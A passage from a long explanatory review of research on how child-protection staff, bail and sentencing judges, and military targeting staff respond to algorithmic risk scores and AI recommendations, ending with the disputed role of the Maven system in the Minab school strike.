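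| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Doctor recorded maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six fell, but none of the decreases is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The six results are also not independent, because one visit for a broken arm can count in several rows.

The main result is for an index of harm that combines the six outcomes. It was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the six outcomes before the trial but not how to combine them. Most of their alternative combinations gave similar results, though a simple count of separate visits fell by 13% with a p-value of 0.10. The largest effect was a 60% reduction in the number of children in the worst 1% on the index, equivalent to about 20 children, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance either. The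 trial is therefore decent evidence that the score protected some children, but weaker evidence about how many.

### Better choices without following the score

Staff investigated the same share of families with and without the score, and in both groups that share hardly varied between low-scoring and high-scoring children. The gain therefore did not come from investigating more high-scoring children.

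Staff nevertheless made better choices about which children to investigate when they had the score. Among children they decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score (p between 0.05 and 0.10), the same pattern as in the invented example above. Among children they did investigate, investigators found injuries on about 11% when staff had the score, compared with 6% when they did not. Investigators did not have access to the score, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder.

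Grimon and Mills give two reasons why a useful score might leave the investigation rate flat. The law ties the decision to what the caller reports, whatever the family's history. Many high-scoring children were also already known to the agency, which in the previous year had investigated 30% of those with the top score. The score estimates how much danger a child is in, but staff have to judge how much a visit would help. Another visit might add little for a child the agency already knows, while a child with a middling score whose circumstances had just changed might benefit a lot.

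To find out what the score did change, the researchers analysed the notes that teams wrote during their discussions. They first sorted the notes into 131 topics by computer and used the topics to predict which teams had seen a score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance (about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing). The researchers then counted particular words and found that teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039).

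The researchers' explanation is that the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for what was new in the report. If so, the score led teams to consider more information but didn't change their options. The word counts alone are weak evidence for this explanation, because the effects are small and the researchers chose which words to group together. Better evidence is that the benefit occurred almost entirely in complicated cases, whether the researchers defined these by signs of uncertainty in the notes, discussions of 15 minutes or more, or a recent hospital visit. That pattern is consistent with the score reducing the work of sorting through records, but it doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that any number on the screen would have reminded staff to think about the family's past.

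Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the score alone had decided, with the 30% of children at highest predicted risk investigated automatically. They assumed, in the score's favour, that none of the children staff investigated would have come to harm because the score passed over them. Even so, staff with the score did slightly better than the score alone under most plausible assumptions about how much an investigation helps. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that staff with the score do better than the score alone. It does suggest that they do no worse, unlike the doctors in the 2024 diagnosis trial, who did worse with GPT-4 than GPT-4 did alone. One likely reason is that staff had the caller's report, which the score didn't use.

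Requiring an investigation of every child who scores 20 would also have helped little. Among top-scoring children whom staff did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when they could. Staff who saw the score had already identified many of the children such a rule would catch.

### Northampton County

A second trial found that staff did act on high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and foster-care placements, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell.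 The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

The fall in later reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than a fall in hospital visits. Children in foster care no longer live with the reported family, so they may be reported less often even if the placement didn't help them. Reports also depend on who is watching. In the Colorado trial, further reports from the police, which are fairly reliable, fell by 12.5%, and those from schools rose by 7.6%. Neither change was statistically significant.

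The scores therefore appear to have worked differently in the two trials. In Colorado, staff seem to have used the score to organise the information they already had, and then decided on other grounds. In Northampton, they concentrated help on the children whom the score ranked highest. The difference may be due to the stage at which staff used the score. A screening team has to decide whether today's report justifies an investigation, and a score that doesn't take that report into account can't be used to decide that. A long-term forecast is more useful to a supervisor deciding how closely to watch a case. A county that judged its tool only by how closely staff followed it would rate the Northampton score a success and the Colorado score a failure, although children seem to have benefited in both places.

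### What teams say when they see a score

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed videos of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Studies in this field rarely have a record of the conversation. The meetings covered 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to a risk score. Grimon and Mills ran their trial elsewhere, and list Douglas County as an earlier user of a similar tool.

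When the score matched the team's view, staff acknowledged it and moved on. One worker said of such a case, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite […] you're good." No one questioned such a score in any meeting.

Staff found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one described a 12 as "a very neutral number for me". This was partly because they misread the scale, on which a 10 looks like even odds. In Douglas County, a score below 9 meant less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and even a 20 meant only 35%. One team that could not decide about a complex case saw an 8 and thought it reflected their own uncertainty, although it was a low score. The software also displayed the percentages, but nobody discussed them. Staff in the other Colorado county also seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score.

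When a score contradicted the team's judgment, staff looked for reasons it might be wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it lacked context. Some of these arguments were sound, because the model had no information about what the caller had said. Others were guesses. For example, staff sometimes assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although this tool did not use criminal records. Staff looked for such reasons only when they disagreed with the score, which made it easier to keep their first opinion.

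A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a team had decided not to investigate a report of physical abuse that lacked key details. After seeing the score of 16, a worker brought up the child's cuts again, and nobody could rule them out as signs of abuse. In the other, an allegation of sexual abuse had a score of 20, and the team arranged for colleagues already working with the family to look into it.

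Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical link between scores and decisions, which they take as confirmation that the scores seldom made staff reconsider. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Grimon and Mills found a similarly flat relationship in a county where the score seems to have improved decisions. The transcripts are better evidence because they show staff seeing the score and keeping their decision.

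The order of work may help explain why the two counties differ. In Douglas County, teams had to reach an initial assessment before looking at the score. In the other county, teams looked at the score after hearing the report and before deliberating. The veterinary radiologists discussed in the section on timing almost never revised a judgement they had made before seeing the AI's output, and the Douglas County teams behaved much the same way. But the counties also differed in their tools, their training and the number of reports studied, so this is only a plausible explanation.

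*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) is a larger study, set in a large western county where a software quirk meant the score could appear in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score led staff to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to choose the less intrusive kind of investigation more often. It made no difference to higher-risk reports, and its modest effects shrank over time. In Northampton, by contrast, only the children at highest risk were treated differently, so it is unclear from the field studies which families a score affects.

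### When the score was wrong

In the experiments with planted errors, professionals often accepted wrong advice. The best evidence on wrong scores in real child-protection work comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County. Some time after introducing its tool, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs as reports came in, so staff had seen the wrong score for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong.

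Nobody had told the call workers in Allegheny County about the fault, so they were most likely wary because they had evidence of their own. They hear the allegation, which the score is meant to supplement, and can look through the records the software uses to calculate the score. By contrast, a radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion beside a mammogram can check it only against the same image.

The finding is limited because many of the errors were mild, so staff were not resisting badly wrong advice. Following wrong scores less often also does not mean that staff made the right decisions, and the selective labels problem makes that hard to check. Still, the study is a useful counterweight to the vignettes because the errors were not planted and the staff knew that real children were involved.

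### The case against the scores

Critics have three main complaints, the first of which is about the data. Tools of this kind draw on records of child protection, public benefits or, in Allegheny County, criminal history. Such records show when a family relies on the state, but not when it pays for private therapy or drug treatment. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an investigation by a campaigning newsletter, calls every input "a proxy for being poor, disabled, or already surveilled".

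Defenders reply that staff without the score look at the same records, so the fair comparison is with their decisions. In the Colorado trial, staff without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the score, the rates were similar. However, only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the score roughly halved gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but those reductions are not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers have since traced to a software error.

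In the same trial, following the score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than unaided staff did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. The critics' complaint about the data therefore seems right about the score by itself, but less clearly right about staff who use it with discretion.

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 US counties. After counties adopted risk-scoring tools, staff confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children and more often among low-income children. The increase among low-income children could mean that staff found more real maltreatment in poor families or that they became more suspicious of those families. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, the study found no clear effect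 on later maltreatment assessments, which gives little support to the first explanation.

The tool's effect on racial disparities remains disputed in Allegheny County as well. A 2022 Associated Press investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, reported Carnegie Mellon University research finding that the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for a "mandatory" neglect investigation. Staff disagreed with the score about a third of the time. NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against unnecessary removals, accepts that the tool reduced the racial gap in opening cases but does not consider this a success. A county can close such a gap by investigating fewer Black families or more white ones, and only the first reduces the number of families investigated.

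The second complaint is about false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 reported children will die or suffer serious injury, and that a tool flags 80% of them along with 5% of the rest. It will flag 16 children correctly and 499 wrongly, so 97% of its alarms will be false. According to PMC Intelligence Desk, a tool in Illinois estimated at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury for more than 4,100 children, and missed children who died. If those probabilities had been right, about 3,700 of the flagged children would have died or been badly hurt. The newsletter also reports 3,829 false alarms in a Los Angeles pilot, although that figure means little without the number of correct alarms.

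The newer tools have fewer false alarms partly because they predict a more common event. Even so, about half of the Colorado children who scored 20 would not be removed within two years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the score leads to. A false alarm does little harm if a team spends five more minutes on a report, but it harms the family much more if it leads to a visit from an investigator.

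Third, critics point to tools that agencies have abandoned. Illinois dropped its tool. Oregon ended its own within weeks of an Associated Press investigation into the tool's racial patterns, according to PMC Intelligence Desk. Los Angeles County "quietly" dropped its first experiment, according to a 2017 NCCPR post cited in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023). But Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification Methodology Report* (2022) describes a later tool that helps supervisors direct resources during investigations.

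These failures show that a bad tool can reach a working agency, but not that the tools in the two trials are bad. A model that gives thousands of children a 90% chance of catastrophe differs from one that gives its highest-scoring group a 48% chance of removal. The critics have a stronger case on openness. PMC Intelligence Desk says that New York City does not tell families, their lawyers or even caseworkers about its model, and that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the Allegheny tool, open since 2022, has produced no public findings.

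The newsletter also objects that the people who built most of these tools are too closely involved in producing the evidence about them. The objection has some merit, since Vaithianathan co-authored the study of morning and afternoon meetings and, with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, leads the research programme that includes the Colorado trial. However, the first study reported small effects that faded, which is an unflattering result, and the second measured harm with hospital records that the tool's developers did not have.

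### Federal pilots and language models

The US government has decided to expand the use of these tools. In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency for child welfare, announced $6 million for pilots and said it aims to take promising county projects to the state level (ACF, 2026). Eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation will receive about $600,000 each for three years from the end of September (StateScoop, *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*). Nebraska is one of the eight states (Nebraska DHHS, *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, 2026).

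Some of the pilots will help to sort hotline calls, the use with the most evidence behind it. Others will concern foster placements, finding children permanent homes or reducing paperwork, and the trials described here provide little evidence on those uses. The grants require an evaluation. An agency would learn far more from it by randomising access, as the Colorado and Northampton trials did, than by comparing the years before and after.

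All the child-protection studies described here tested numerical scores, not LLM assistants, so they can't show whether a system that reads a report and drafts an assessment would improve social workers' decisions or change the options they consider. This question matters now in the United Kingdom, where the government is supporting local authorities in using AI in children's social care. In *Predictive AI in children's social care*, the family-law barrister Baljinder Bath argues for a pause.

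The Colorado result may not carry over to LLMs. Grimon and Mills think the score helped partly because it left out the current allegation. Staff knew about this gap and knew that judging the new report was their job. An LLM that had read the report would assess it too. It might pick up a detail that a tired team had overlooked, but the team would lose one way to tell when the LLM was wrong.

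## Risk scores in courts and recommendations in military targeting

A judge at a bail hearing has to predict how an arrested person will behave. US courts often give judges a risk score for this, calculated from old records. Unlike the Colorado child-protection score, the court tools usually also recommend a decision.

### What a judge sees

Dane County, Wisconsin, uses the Public Safety Assessment, which has nine inputs based on a person's age and criminal history, not race or gender. The judge receives two six-level scores, one for the risk that the person will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, along with a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with the county's tolerance for risk to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit.

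*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the judge's report also contains facts the tool does not use, such as a description of the charges and the defendant's address. Judges there usually decide from this report before the hearing, which generally lasts less than five minutes.

Most court tools use traditional statistical formulas and not machine learning, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts. Given one defendant who later misbehaves and one who does not, the pretrial tools they cover rank the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time. (The figure for the Colorado child-protection score was 76%.)

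Judges received recommendations before risk scores existed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. They also cite experiments in which professional judges showed anchoring. A risk score may therefore replace an existing anchor.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

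As the first section described, researchers in Dane County randomised whether the judge saw the tool's output. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published the first analysis in 2023 and found no significant effect on the judge's errors. Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues then compared the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

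| Tool's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge had not seen the score | Judge had seen the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 75.5% of cases when the judge had seen the score and in 69.9% when the judge had not. Without the comparison group, the 75.5% agreement would have made the score seem far more influential than it was. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases either way, so the score slightly changed which defendants had to pay but not how many did.

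The score did not significantly change how often the judge made a mistake, either by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well or by releasing someone who then missed court or was arrested again. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large effect is unlikely. This result calls for some caution because the same judge decided cases with and without the score. A judge who sees the score in half the hearings may learn which factors raise or lower it and apply that knowledge in the other half, which would shrink the difference. The researchers assumed this did not happen, and analysed only first arrests to make that assumption more plausible.

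The score alone would have required cash bail from about 36% of people, and so would have imposed it needlessly more often than the judge did. Whether that makes the score worse depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a wrong release. For missed court dates, the data clearly favour the judge only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. For violent crime, they favour the judge even if it is only 0.35 times as bad. This is probably because only 5% of people were arrested for a violent crime, so nearly all cash bail imposed to prevent one is needless. The data did not clearly favour the score at any ratio the researchers tried.

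Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model. It too would have imposed much more needless cash bail than the judge did. A current model might do better, but it would still have only the information in those inputs.

### Better and worse overrides

A judge may override a recommendation because she has relevant information that the tool lacks, such as a threat the defendant made to a witness. She may be reacting to something irrelevant, such as the defendant's manner. Or she may agree with the tool's risk estimate but accept more or less risk than its designers did. This last reason is a difference in values, so a study of judges' skill has to separate it from the other two.

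Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. A risk-scoring tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of those defendants and detained 12% of those the tool recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode the tool in 18% of cases.

The researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Matching the rates removes the effect of leniency, so any difference in results comes from how well the judge and the tool rank defendants.

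The selective labels problem arises here too, because the judge detained some of those low-scoring defendants. Released defendants with the same scores are a poor guide, because the judge may have detained the others for good reasons that the score doesn't reflect. The city assigned cases to whichever judge was on shift, which was close to random, and the researchers used this to estimate the missing outcomes:

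1. They took all defendants at or below a given score. Because assignment was nearly random, every judge saw a similar mix of these people.
2. They compared judges who released different shares of this group. Suppose that judges who released 80% of it saw 12% of those released misbehave, and judges who released 90% saw 14% (these figures are invented).
3. They extended that line to a release rate of 100%, which here gives 16%. This estimates what would have happened if the court had released everyone at or below that score.
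4. They repeated this for other scores, and compared each judge's actual misconduct rate with the estimate for the same release rate.

Without the near-random assignment, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

Using the extended line, the researchers estimate that overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done no worse if they had picked their overrides at random. These results depend on the extended line being about right and on judges caring only about misconduct, which is all the law there allows them to consider. The results changed little when the researchers extended the line in other ways or counted only one kind of misconduct.

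The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on the records it uses, so a court could not identify its better judges from their override rates. The two groups also had similar experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The groups differed in how they used facts that the tool ignored. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk, and too little to warning signs that pretrial staff had noted. They also detained more low-risk defendants after someone in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though that arrest was not evidence about the next defendant.

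These results seem to contradict the Dane County trial, in which the judge did at least as well as the score. But the Dane County comparison tested the tool's recommendations, including the point at which it switches to cash bail, while Angelova and colleagues tested only how well the tool ranks people. An invented example shows how a tool can rank people better than a judge and still make worse recommendations. Suppose 20 of 100 arrested people would misbehave if released:

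| | People given cash bail | Of those, would have misbehaved | Needless cash bail | Wrong releases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 9 | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| Tool as designed | 36 | 14 | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Tool limited to its 25 highest scores | 25 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 23 |

The tool as designed makes one more error than the judge, but it would make four fewer if the county raised the threshold. A similar threshold effect may explain part of the disagreement, although the two places also have different tools and judges.

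Both studies suggest that whether an override is allowed should depend on who makes it, which courts would find hard to put into practice. The estimates for individual judges in the mid-Atlantic city were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. Training could be more practical, since the worse judges made specific mistakes.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges consider more than the risk of future crime when sentencing. In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk assessment for people convicted of felonies, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines how sentencing changed afterward.

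Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But Stevenson and Doleac detected no fall in incarceration and no gain in public safety, because judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied. The tool's influence also faded over time.

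Some of these departures may be reasonable. Young people reoffend more often, so a risk tool tends to score them higher, while a judge may see youth as a reason for mercy. In the researchers' simulations, judges who followed the recommendations strictly would have imprisoned fewer people but given young people longer sentences, and reoffending would have risen slightly. The reoffending estimate assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned the more dangerous people at each score, the true rise would be larger.

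The departures that depend on race are much harder to defend. They are a reason not to treat every override as useful human judgement, since the judge's discretion seems to have let bias back into the decision.

### A recommendation as cover

A recommendation can change a decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

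Albright suggests that following the tool's recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The mock jurors described in the section on clinics were similarly lenient toward radiologists who had agreed with an AI system. This incentive may lead to extra scans in medicine, but it can lead to more releases in court.

The average effect of these tools on courts nevertheless looks small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, in which risk tools were associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and slightly less reoffending (0.85). More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the only randomised trial found no effect. The reviewers see no sign that judges treat the tools as a shortcut. That seems right for judges as a group, but the effects could still be large in marginal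 cases.

### Military staff

The evidence on military decisions is weaker than the evidence on judges and much weaker than that on doctors. Researchers have tested medical AI in randomised trials with working clinicians and thousands of patients. In the best military experiments, members of the public and officer cadets identified aircraft in pictures. The most detailed account of a real military failure comes from press reports about an unpublished investigation.

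Better evidence is becoming more important because armed forces already use these systems in war. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, then classifies and prioritises possible targets. It also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Using Maven, about 20 people in one US Army corps matched the targeting performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell of more than 2,000.

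*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described the adviser either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing.

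People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more willing to follow a wrong recommendation. But the participants were members of the public, with no military training and nothing at stake.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described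 as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

The researchers suggest that military education explains the difference, but they did not test this. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and scored 52% in the practice rounds, little better than guessing between two answers. The cadets scored 77%. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but cannot remove every difference between the groups.

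Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases. That figure probably exaggerates under-reliance, because they counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch to it. The 236 cadets made 1,180 easier identifications, about 44% of them (roughly 520) with AI advice. The percentages are out of 516, so they seem to include cases in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer would then count as rejecting the AI's advice.

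Relying too little on a system can also be deadly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Cadets are future officers, and few have made a decision in combat. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers in mid-career or later. They also cite a 2025 survey experiment by Paul Lushenko on trust in AI within the US military. Such surveys measure what military staff think of AI but don't test whether they can spot a wrong target.

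### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

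Accounts largely agree about the faulty intelligence. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound until a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as military.

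The role of AI is in dispute. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to the teams that protect civilians and an order for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to check each target. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data Maven uses or any flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials had said in March that humans, not AI, were to blame.

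If the officials are right, staff made an omission error. Palantir's reply does not contradict that, because software can work as designed while its users expect it to do more. After the strike, the company built new tools to look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. According to the officials, some military staff did not know what Maven left unchecked, whereas child-protection staff in Colorado knew what their score left out.

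It is much harder to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. Planners working by hand from the same database would have seen the same wrong label, so the label alone is not evidence against Maven. But they could not have prepared so many targets so quickly, and might have spent longer on each one. If so, the harm came partly from commanders' decision to use the time AI saved to strike more targets rather than check each one more carefully. Testing whether individual staff defer to recommendations would not detect this.

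Public evidence cannot settle the question. Much of the later coverage repeats one Bloomberg report, so those articles are not independent sources. The officials spoke anonymously and could not share everything they knew, and both they and Palantir have reasons to put the blame elsewhere. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

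More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes. Part of the answer could be in Maven's records, if they show what the system displayed about the site, who approved the target, and how long that person looked at it.
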